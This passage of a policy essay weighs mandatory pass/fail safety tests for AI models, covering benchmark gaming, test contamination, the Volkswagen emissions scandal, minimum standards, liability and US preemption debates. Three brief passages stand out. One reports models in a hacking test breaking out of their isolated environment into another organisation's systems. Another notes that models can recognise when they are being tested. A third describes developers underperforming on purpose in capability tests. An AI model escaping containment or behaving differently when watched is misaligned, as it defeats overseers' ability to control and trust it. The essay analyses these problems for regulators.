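A model with a true failure rate of 6%, just over the limit, has roughly a 27% chance of passing the 300-request test (q = 0.27). With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.73^3, or about 61%. With ten, it is about 96%, though the model is no safer. Retries help a much worse model less. One that fails 8% of requests has about a 3% chance of passing per attempt, and about a 25% chance of passing at least once in ten.

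Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one available to the public.

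To measure the advantage, the team entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between those. The gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, so luck alone can move a model several places. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates any developer's result.

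A developer can also gain by choosing among tests. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five safety benchmarks, all based on AI companies' usage policies, and graded 13 open models' answers to each benchmark's requests with all five scoring methods. One benchmark's own method classified about 97% of the answers to its requests as unsafe, while the other four methods classified between 12% and 45% of the same answers as unsafe.

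A law that required developers to pass "a recognised safety test" would therefore let them look for a lenient scoring method. This would mainly help middling models, because the safest and least safe ones kept roughly the same rank under each method. To prevent this, a regulator has to specify the scoring method as well as the questions and the pass mark.

### Training on the questions

Test answers can leak into a model without anyone intending to cheat. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, contains 500 problems from real open-source software. The model must write a repair that passes a set of hidden checks. Developers widely used the scores to show how well new models could program.

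OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark that February, one of which is that many of its checks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned.

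The second fault is that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair from only a short snippet of the problem's description. The two faults made each other worse, because a model that had memorized the original code could supply a detail that a skilled programmer could not have guessed.

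OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Lawmakers who required the first test and then switched to the second would have chosen a flawed test twice in a year.

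Leaks seem to be getting more common. In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported conclusive evidence of test examples in the data used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The study recalculates scores by marking every leaked example as wrong. This may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of them without the leak.

The evidence on safety tests is more limited. *GuardNet* (2026) examined a filter that detects attempts to manipulate a chatbot. The filter got a perfect score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 new examples. *GuardNet* attributes the difference to memorisation, though the new examples may also have been of a kind the filter wasn't built to catch.

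*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models on a safety benchmark from 2024 and on rewritten versions of its requests. On a scale where 1 means refusing everything, the average score was only 0.06 lower on the rewritten requests, but Kimi K2 dropped from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49. Those two models might have learned the old requests. But the new requests were also more realistic, and some began with an appeal to authority, so they may have been harder to refuse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need new requests that are as hard to refuse as the old ones.

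*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five kinds of leak, and keeping the questions secret deals with only one of them. Even when the questions are secret, a model may have read the documents they came from, or may already know the outcome of an event it is asked to predict. The questions may also be new but follow a familiar pattern, and a model with tools may find the answers during the test.

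In July 2026, models taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into another organisation's systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key. This was a single case, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, but it shows that testers can't assume an isolated environment will contain a model that is good at hacking.

The main weakness of a refusal test is probably that its requests follow a familiar pattern. If all of a regulator's requests are polite single sentences, a developer can write thousands more and train the model on them. This is partly what the regulator wants, because the model will then refuse such requests from real users too. But the score will be weak evidence of how the model responds to requests in other styles.

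Leaked answers raise a model's score, which is no help to a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test. The easy way to game that kind of test is to put little effort into it, for example by giving the model few attempts or poor tools. Outsiders can rarely check this. Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% of the documents they studied reported how much effort testers had put into getting the best out of a model. (The people classifying the documents often disagreed with each other, so the figure is approximate.)

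### Software that recognised the test

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software to detect official emissions tests. According to a violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These signals closely matched the official test procedure.

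During a test, Volkswagen's software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which can damage the lungs, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 11 million cars worldwide reportedly had the software.

Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that American carmakers had to test cars already in use, and that the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Neither kind of check revealed Volkswagen's defeat devices. Repeating a test does little good if the product can detect it each time.

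The discovery was partly an accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), a research centre at West Virginia University. In spring 2013 the centre's researchers tested two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW sold in America, both in a laboratory and on the road. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW met the limit, which suggests that doing so was technically possible.

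Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered a recall. It admitted the truth more than two years after the road tests.

Europe had been studying road tests for years before the scandal. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test on the road, with portable measuring equipment, as well as an improved laboratory test. Because the portable equipment was less precise, the EU allowed higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car was 80 milligrams per kilometre, and the road limit was at first 2.1 times that, or 168 milligrams. The road limit later fell to 1.43 times and then 1.1 times the laboratory limit.

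The size of that allowance was partly a political decision. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) notes that an earlier proposal for 128 milligrams would have reduced pollution further. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no authority to set such allowances itself and should have used the ordinary legislative process, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the rules. A regulator that chose the pass mark for an AI test could face a similar challenge if the law didn't clearly give it that power.

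The road test seems to have worked. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports road tests of 117 cars. Most diesels approved under the old rules emitted up to several grams per kilometre, many times the limit. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits. This is strong evidence that the cars' behaviour changed, although the Commission was assessing its own policy.

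Manufacturers can also game the road test, because it covers only certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles. The auditors warned that manufacturers might design for those conditions and leave emissions high outside them, much as the SUV makers had strengthened one side. The auditors suggested also testing cars outside the official range.

AI models can also show signs of recognising that they are being tested, so a test that resembles ordinary use gives better evidence than one that is easy to spot.

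### What the remedies cost

Keeping questions secret is the usual defence against training on the test. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons with 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 confidential prompts for official grading. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and shares the rest on request. It also holds prompts in reserve, so that it can rotate them into the official set and look for signs that developers have tuned their models to the old ones.

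The main difficulty in replacing test requests is writing new ones that are as hard as the old ones, so that this year's scores can be compared with last year's. Secrecy also starts to fail as soon as a test begins if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the requests have to be sent there. Singh and colleagues point out that companies running their own models on Chatbot Arena could collect every request sent to them. A regulator would have to retire requests after use, forbid developers from keeping them, or send them through ordinary customer accounts.

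Limiting retests makes a lucky pass less likely. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, without letting companies withdraw any, and capping the number of versions a company may test at once, for example at three. A strict limit on retests would be unfair in a compulsory test, because a model with a true failure rate of 4% meets the requirement but sometimes fails the 300-request test by chance.

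A larger retest would be fairer than a ban. Suppose any model that fails the first test must then take retests of 3,000 requests, with 150 failures allowed. The model that fails 6% of requests would have about a 1% chance of passing each retest, so its chance of passing within three attempts would fall from 61% to about 28%. The model that fails 4% would almost certainly pass its first retest. Only models that have failed once would need the extra testing, though each retest would use up 3,000 secret requests.

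This limits only official attempts. A developer can still test fifty versions in private and pick the one that scores highest on its own practice requests. Some of that score will be luck, which won't carry over to fresh official requests, so private practice helps mainly by finding a version that is actually better, or at least better at that style of request.

Testing the deployed version prevents a company from submitting one model and selling another. A regulator can use a digital fingerprint to check that a file of model weights is the one that was tested, but this doesn't cover the instructions, filters and other software around a chatbot's model. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters blocked every request before it reached the model. Those scores are fair for customers who get the same filters, but not for a company that runs the model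 without them. Testing the finished product also leaves less time to fix problems before launch.

Random checks after release are the best protection against a product that behaves well only in the official test, provided that they don't just repeat that test. The EPA's routine checks didn't catch Volkswagen, but independent researchers did by driving the cars on ordinary roads. The EU now lets outside groups test cars too, though the auditors expected the high cost to limit this. Checks on a public chatbot would be much cheaper, but if a developer's terms of use forbid dangerous requests, the law would need to protect researchers who send them to test the model.

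Penalties for concealment matter most when a company lies, but even a large penalty is a weak deterrent if the company thinks nobody will find out. American law had long banned devices that defeat emission controls, and regulators had repeatedly caught manufacturers using them since the 1970s. Regulators accused Volkswagen itself in 1973, and in 1998 Honda had to pay $267 million in fines and pollution measures. Volkswagen later used such devices anyway, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

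An AI law could penalise specific acts, such as submitting a different version from the one on sale, or hiding a failed test, as Celotex did with its first mock-up wall. Penalising a developer whenever its model behaved better in a test than in use would be much harder, because training can produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. If the law punished developers for discovering the problem, they might stop looking for it. Requiring them to report it, and penalising only concealment, would avoid that.

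### Secret questions and the right to know the rule

A company that might lose the right to sell its product should be able to find out what the law requires. The EU's Court of Justice relied on a similar principle when it gave the public access to harmonised standards. But if developers can read every test question, they can train their models on the questions. Companies that take the Chinese officials' secret test, by contrast, may not learn why they failed.

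The regulator can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the rule and keeping only the test items secret. In a driving test, for example, learners can study everything they have to do, but they don't know which junctions they will meet. For the refusal test, the regulator could publish the kinds of request that a model must refuse, the languages, the scoring method, the pass mark and a large practice set. It would keep only the 300 requests secret until the test.

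This works well for clear requests but badly for ambiguous ones, such as questions about how viruses spread, where the hidden examples effectively become the rule and the developer can't tell which responses will pass. The regulator would then have to publish more examples or leave such questions out of the test.

Secrecy also makes a faulty test harder to notice. OpenAI could find the faults in the two coding benchmarks because it could read the problems and the checks. If a secret safety test had similar faults, a safe model might fail and its developer would be unable to show why. Independent experts could review the questions in confidence beforehand, but this would add cost and give more people a chance to leak them.

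After a failed test, the regulator could show the developer the requests that its model got wrong, along with the answers and grades. The developer could then appeal against a mistaken grade, and the regulator would retire those requests and use new ones in the retest. With 16 failures out of 300, the regulator would need to replace only 16 requests to give the developer a fair hearing. It would need to replace more if the developer has kept copies of all 300.

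## Do minimum standards become the most that anyone does?

An honest test that nobody games could still hold safety back if it discouraged companies or governments from going further than it requires. Critics call this "floors become ceilings", a phrase that covers three different claims:

- Companies do only what the minimum requires.
- Courts excuse a company that met the minimum, even if its product was dangerous.
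- A national or European minimum stops lower governments from setting stricter rules.

### Do companies stop at the minimum?

In theory, a minimum standard can improve even products that already exceed it. Hayne Leland showed one way in a 1979 paper on licensing. In his model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy, so they pay only what an average product is worth. The best products cost more than that to make, so their sellers may leave the market.

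Here is an invented example with four sellers:

| Seller | What the product is worth to a buyer | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $10 |
| B | $40 | $25 |
| C | $60 | $45 |
| D | $80 | $65 |

If all four sell, buyers pay the average of $50, so D loses money and leaves. The average falls to $40, and C leaves too. A and B remain, at a price of $30. Now suppose a regulator bans products worth less than $40. A has to go, and B and C can both sell at $50, which covers C's costs. The ban has removed the worst product and brought back one that is better than the law requires. (D still stays out, because the average with D would be only $60.)

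Leland found that a minimum standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality and improving it costs little. He also warned that an industry allowed to set its own minimum would tend to set it too high, to keep out competitors.

In Leland's model, each seller's quality is fixed, and the minimum only changes who sells. In Uri Ronnen's 1991 model, two firms choose their quality, and buyers can see it. The firms avoid making similar products because they would then have to compete harder on price. A minimum forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which narrows the gap in quality between them. The better firm improves as well, to restore some of that gap.

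The effect on the better firm can be small. Suppose buyers range evenly from people who don't care about quality to those who care a great deal, and the cost of developing a product rises with the square of its quality. If the minimum is 50% above what the cheaper firm would have chosen, the better firm improves its product by just under 2% and charges about 7% less, because competition is fiercer. Tommaso Valletti later showed that the benefit of a minimum depends on how firms compete. If they choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, even a mild minimum reduces total welfare.

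Both Leland and Ronnen assume that buyers will pay for quality. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot's accuracy but doubtful for its refusal to help someone make a nerve agent, because most of the people at risk are not customers. A developer that cared only about profit would have no reason to exceed the pass mark on such a test by more than the margin it needs to avoid failing by chance.

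Publishing only whether a model passed makes developers more likely to stop at the minimum, because the public can't tell a passing model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests from one that refuses 95%.

Some of the best evidence that a pass mark redirects effort comes from Chicago's schools. In 2010, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach published a study of two reforms there, a 1996 district scheme and the federal No Child Left Behind Act from 2002. Both reforms judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a set score. The researchers compared fifth-graders who took a test once it counted with earlier pupils who had taken the same test when little depended on it, matching them by their third-grade scores.

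Pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably in reading and mathematics, but roughly the weakest fifth did not, and results for the strongest pupils were mixed. Pass marks differed between years and grades, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers gave more attention to pupils near the current mark. Under these rules, a teacher gained nothing by helping a pupil who was certain to pass or had no realistic chance of passing.

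An AI developer divides its time among languages and hazards, much as a teacher divides time among pupils. If the pass mark applies to one average, as in China's test, the easiest way to gain a few points is to work on whatever the model almost gets right and neglect the hazards where it does badly. The Chicago results are weaker evidence that a pass mark makes good performers worse, because the strongest pupils did not clearly do worse.

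Companies sometimes do much more than the law requires. *Shades of Green*, a 2003 book by Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The mills generally polluted less than their permits allowed. Managers wanted room for error, and they expected the rules to tighten. They also worried about neighbours and environmental groups, who could cause trouble for a mill that smelled or fouled a river even if it was within the law. The book calls what these groups expect of a mill its "social licence".

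The social licence had a limited effect. The most expensive improvements came mainly from regulation, and when managers did more than the rules required, it was mostly where they could afford to. The same researchers later studied small American trucking companies, which also pollute but compete fiercely and attract little public attention. They found little sign that those companies went beyond the rules.

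The leading AI developers are more like the mills, because they are large and closely watched and they expect stricter laws. A small company that adapts an open model is more like a trucking firm. Even the large developers may not keep up their voluntary safety measures. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so it has an interest in saying this. But if the claim is true, the developers backed away from their promises when there was no legal minimum, and a minimum would at least have limited how far they could go.

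A public rating gives companies a reason to exceed the minimum. Euro NCAP, a programme backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has crash-tested cars and published star ratings since 1997. Volvo's S40 earned four stars for protecting its occupants in July 1997, after carmakers had complained that the tests were too severe for any car to do so.

Euro NCAP's star ratings go beyond the legal requirements. The Fiat Punto got no stars in 2017 but was still legal to sell. An earlier version had earned five stars in 2005, but by 2017 the design was old and Euro NCAP had made its tests harder. A Swedish study of real crashes, by Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall, found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. Safety-minded companies may also have built better cars in ways that the tests didn't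 measure, but the stars were still a useful guide.

Euro NCAP also rated how well cars protected pedestrians in a collision. For years those scores lagged well behind the scores for occupants, presumably because few people choose a car for pedestrian safety. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the scores into one overall rating, so a carmaker that wanted five stars had to protect pedestrians too. An AI rating would face the same problem, because a company choosing a chatbot for its customers cares about accuracy and leaks of private data but may not care whether the chatbot refuses to help make weapons such as nerve agents. A single grade could cover all three.

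### Does passing protect a company in court?

In the United States, minimum standards usually don't become the most that anyone does, though there are important exceptions. The best-known case on doing only what is customary is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed a forecast that led other tugs to take shelter.

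Few tug owners supplied radio receivers at the time, and no law required them to. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what is required.

*The T.J. Hooper* was about an industry's habits, but American courts generally treat regulations similarly. A jury may count compliance with the applicable safety rule in the manufacturer's favour and still find the product defective. Some states give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question, but an injured person can rebut this, for example by showing that the standard was inadequate.

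The result is much the same under European law. In the Irish case about cracked floors, the presumption of conformity did not bind the judge. Since 1985, compliance with the rules has protected a manufacturer from strict liability for a defect only if a mandatory rule caused it.

A company gets much stronger protection when a lawsuit would conflict with federal law. Three US Supreme Court decisions show when this protection applies.

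- **Geier v. American Honda (2000).** Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and argued that it should have had an airbag. Federal rules required only some of that year's cars to have airbags or other automatic restraints. The Court ruled against Geier by 5 to 4, because regulators had deliberately chosen a gradual start and a mix of devices. A lawsuit that in effect demanded airbags in every such car would have upset that plan.
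- **Riegel v. Medtronic (2008).** A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The federal law on medical devices forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held by 8 to 1 that this also blocks most lawsuits over the design of a device that has been through the strictest federal review.
- **Williamson v. Mazda (2011).** Thanh Williamson died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. Federal rules let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. The Court unanimously let the family sue, because the regulators had allowed the choice mainly to save money and had no important policy of preserving it.

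After *Williamson*, a rule that permits a weaker design can protect a manufacturer that chooses it only if the rule reflects a deliberate policy of giving manufacturers options, as in *Geier*.

The law at issue in *Geier* stated that complying with a safety standard did not exempt anyone from liability under the common law (the law that judges develop case by case). The Court decided that this sentence did not protect a claim that conflicted with the regulators' aims. A legislator who wants to preserve lawsuits therefore needs to do more than copy that sentence into an AI bill.

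A respectable argument for some protection is that a jury that sees only the injured person may weigh a product's benefits and risks less well than officials who have examined it closely. In *Riegel*, the Court noted that the strict review took officials an average of 1,200 hours per device. In an earlier case about a pacemaker, it had allowed a lawsuit over a device that had gone through a much lighter procedure of about 20 hours. A test of 300 requests is clearly closer to the lighter procedure. It measures a single behaviour, so passing it shows very little about a case in which, say, the developer's chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug.

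One American proposal would shield AI companies' auditors from lawsuits, rather than the companies themselves. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would have required large developers to hire licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Nobody could sue an auditor over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed unless they could prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that the auditor's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. An auditor that overlooked an obvious anomaly, as TÜV Rheinland did with the breast implants, would be immune. Immunity might attract more auditors to a small field, but it removes one of the few reasons for an auditor to upset the client that pays it.

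The draft expressly preserved common-law remedies against developers. Its successor, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), is less clear. The section on state law preserves "generally applicable laws" but does not mention the common law. Negligence law applies to nearly everyone, so the clause probably preserves it. But the Court in *Riegel* treated a jury's verdict as a state "requirement", and the bill forbids certain new state requirements for AI developers. A developer's lawyers would certainly argue that these include negligence verdicts.

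### Can a state or country demand more?

In the EU, whether a minimum standard also becomes the maximum depends on the kind of law. Under minimum harmonisation, European law sets a floor and each country may be stricter, as with much of the law on workplace safety. Under full harmonisation, countries may not go above or below the European rule on the matters it covers. Toy safety law works this way, so a country can't block a toy that complies.

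Full harmonisation can stop a government from requiring more than the European standard without stopping companies from doing more. When new European limits on heavy metals in toys came in, Germany asked to keep its own for several substances, including arsenic, antimony and mercury, because it believed they protected children better. The European Commission refused for those three, and in 2015 the Court of Justice rejected Germany's appeal because Germany had not shown that its limits were more protective. German toymakers were still free to use less arsenic than the European limit allowed.

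The EU AI Act is mostly a full-harmonisation law. According to its first recital, member states cannot restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows them to. The Act allows stricter national rules in a few areas, such as worker protection. If the EU adopted a mandatory refusal test with a 95% pass mark, France probably could not require 99%.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been one of the main obstacles to a federal AI law in the United States. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a narrower proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

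The draft defined development broadly enough to include deciding, before release, whether a model meets safety thresholds. It would have voided a state law that required a developer to run the 300-request test before releasing a model. But the draft preserved state laws on offering AI products to the public, so a state might instead have barred companies from offering its residents a chatbot that answers more than 15 of 300 dangerous requests. The developer would have to do the same work under either law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* makes the general point that many state laws don't separate development from deployment, and that courts would have to decide which ones survive.

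The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. This would have strengthened some rules and weakened others. The draft would have added licensed auditors, which neither California nor New York requires. But Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas the draft allowed 15 days unless someone was in imminent danger. New York could not have kept its shorter deadline.

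Brad Carson, the president of ARI, complained that a bipartisan draft of federal AI legislation takes the floor set by state AI laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption of state laws.

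Timing was another concern, because preemption can take effect the day a law passes, while the draft gave developers up to a year to hire their first auditor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned about this gap in comments on federal proposals that June. Evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors will take years to build, and if state law is preempted before they are ready, no rules may apply in the meantime.

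**The case for one rulebook.** Supporters of preemption are right that one state's rules on how to build a model affect everyone, because a developer usually trains a single model for the whole country. A commentary in Lawfare used this argument to support leaving the regulation of model development to Congress. Industry groups also object to the cost of keeping up with so many laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

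CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from AI being adopted faster, which CCIA assumed, so the estimate depends on that assumption being right.

For simple tests, the patchwork of state standards may be less of a burden than it sounds. Suppose three states require a model to refuse 95%, 97% and 99% of the same dangerous requests. A model that reliably refuses more than 99% satisfies all of them, and running two more automated tests costs little. Conflicting requirements are a bigger problem. If one state required chatbots to refuse certain medical questions and another limited refusals of those same questions, no single model could satisfy both, and the developer would have to sell different versions in different states.

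Some also object on democratic grounds to letting states set stricter standards, because if developers build one model to satisfy the strictest large state, California's legislators in effect choose the standard for Texas. Defenders of state laws answer that states have acted while Congress has stalled, and that a federal standard states may not exceed will be hard to correct if it is too weak. The disagreement is largely about whether Congress can be trusted to set a good standard and keep it current, and its record on technology gives the defenders the stronger argument for now.

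In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The bill dropped the earlier general ban on state laws about development. Instead, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risks: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This clause had no expiry date, unlike the earlier three-year freeze.

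The word "new" is confusing, because the clause was aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The clause would have barred states from requiring an outside body to certify, before release, that a model refuses weapons requests. Read literally, though, it might still have let states require developers to run the test themselves, as long as they didn't have to report the results to anyone, which is the version of the test that is easiest to fake. The clause would not have covered a test of whether a chatbot admits to being an AI, since that has little to do with catastrophe.

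In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after Stan's report, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for "a strong floor" that states could add to.

By November the House sponsors had moved in that direction. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes the clause in the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the bill. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text was not yet public. Three other House members also published an outline on 19 November, for the SAFE AI Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety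 Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Neither outline is law, and the exact wording will matter. "More protective" is easy to judge if a state requires 99% refusals and the federal minimum is 95%, but much harder if the state replaces the federal test with a different one.

### Keeping a floor a floor

Whether companies do more than the minimum depends on their incentives, and a legislator can't make them do more just by declaring that the standard is only a minimum. The wording of the law mostly determines whether compliance blocks lawsuits or stricter state laws.

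A regulator could give developers a reason to exceed the minimum by setting a separate pass mark for each hazard and publishing each model's scores alongside the pass. An independent body could add a graded rating, as Euro NCAP does for cars, and government departments could buy only from developers with a high grade. This purchasing rule would help reduce dangers to third parties, which ordinary customers have little reason to pay to prevent.

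The pass mark could also rise on a schedule. Japan's Top Runner programme sets future energy-efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators based on the most efficient ones already on sale. A company that already meets the new standard when it takes effect gains an advantage over its rivals. But a company might also hide how well its products can perform to avoid a harder target later. An AI developer would find this harder if outsiders could test its model through an ordinary account.

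ARI proposes that compliance not create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. That wording would rule out a presumption like the one in Texas. Because of *Geier*, the law should also say that its tests are minimum requirements and that Congress does not aim to preserve developers' freedom to do less.

A floor clause in the federal law could let states set stricter requirements, and override a state's rule only where a developer can't obey both it and the federal one. This would deal with contradictory limits on refusals while still letting states require a higher score. If Congress insists on a single national test, it could at least delay preemption until the test exists and developers have to pass it, and make preemption lapse if the regulator fails to update the test on time. Industry would then have a reason to want the federal test finished and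 kept current.

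## Should pass/fail tests be mandatory for AI models?

Most American proposals of 2026 would require only a handful of companies to have their most advanced models examined for catastrophic dangers, and would leave much of the verdict to the examiner's judgement. A simple test for every general-purpose model would cover many more developers but check much less about each model, so a good argument for one approach can be a poor argument for the other.

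### What the US government does now

Federal law does not yet require developers to test a model before releasing it. The Trump administration first focused on beating China in AI and removing rules that might slow American companies, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit frontier models (the most advanced ones) for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, as two members of Congress explain in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

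By mid-September the leading developers had also voluntarily agreed to let others see more of their work on these models. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies called such commitments a step forward in their letter to the Senate, but objected that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups wanted the government to set binding standards and independent auditors to check that companies meet them.

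*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers can meet this requirement before the auditors have found anything.

The reviews may also be less voluntary than they look. One bill now in Congress would require government approval for each release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Informal approval is quick to set up, but a company may not know what standard it has to meet or how to appeal, as with the Chinese officials' hidden test.

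### What the companies want

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for regulating advanced AI somewhat like aviation, where a government agency must approve an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers. Aviation regulators have detailed standards and decades of accident investigations to draw on, yet the FAA still missed the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX.

Anthropic's June framework would require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates research in ways that worsen the other three. Developers would publish the results, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's risk report. Anthropic's summary of the plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the government should also have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases.

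The framework offers lawmakers several ways to do this. In one, an agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models for any of four reasons:

- The developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

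Anthropic also suggests optional limits on the agency's power. One would require the agency to go to court for every remedy, and another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second limit, the agency could not stop a model that alarmed its own experts if the developer and the evaluator both thought the model was safe and the required paperwork was complete. The choice of evaluator would therefore be very important.

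In October, Politico published a narrower draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Unlike a policy paper, a bill has to win votes, but the difference between the two is a reason to judge companies by the legal text they support.

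According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Amodei also called for "pacing the frontier", with independent evaluators inside the laboratories and safety standards coordinated between developers and governments.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, favours an industry-funded standards body. The engineers' society that wrote America's boiler code is a precedent. Such a body could probably hire testers faster than a government, but it would depend on the companies it judged, and it would need legal backing to keep an unsafe model off the market.

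OpenAI made its own request to Congress in September. That month, Senator Adam Schiff welcomed that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he singled out the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said legislation should require them everywhere.

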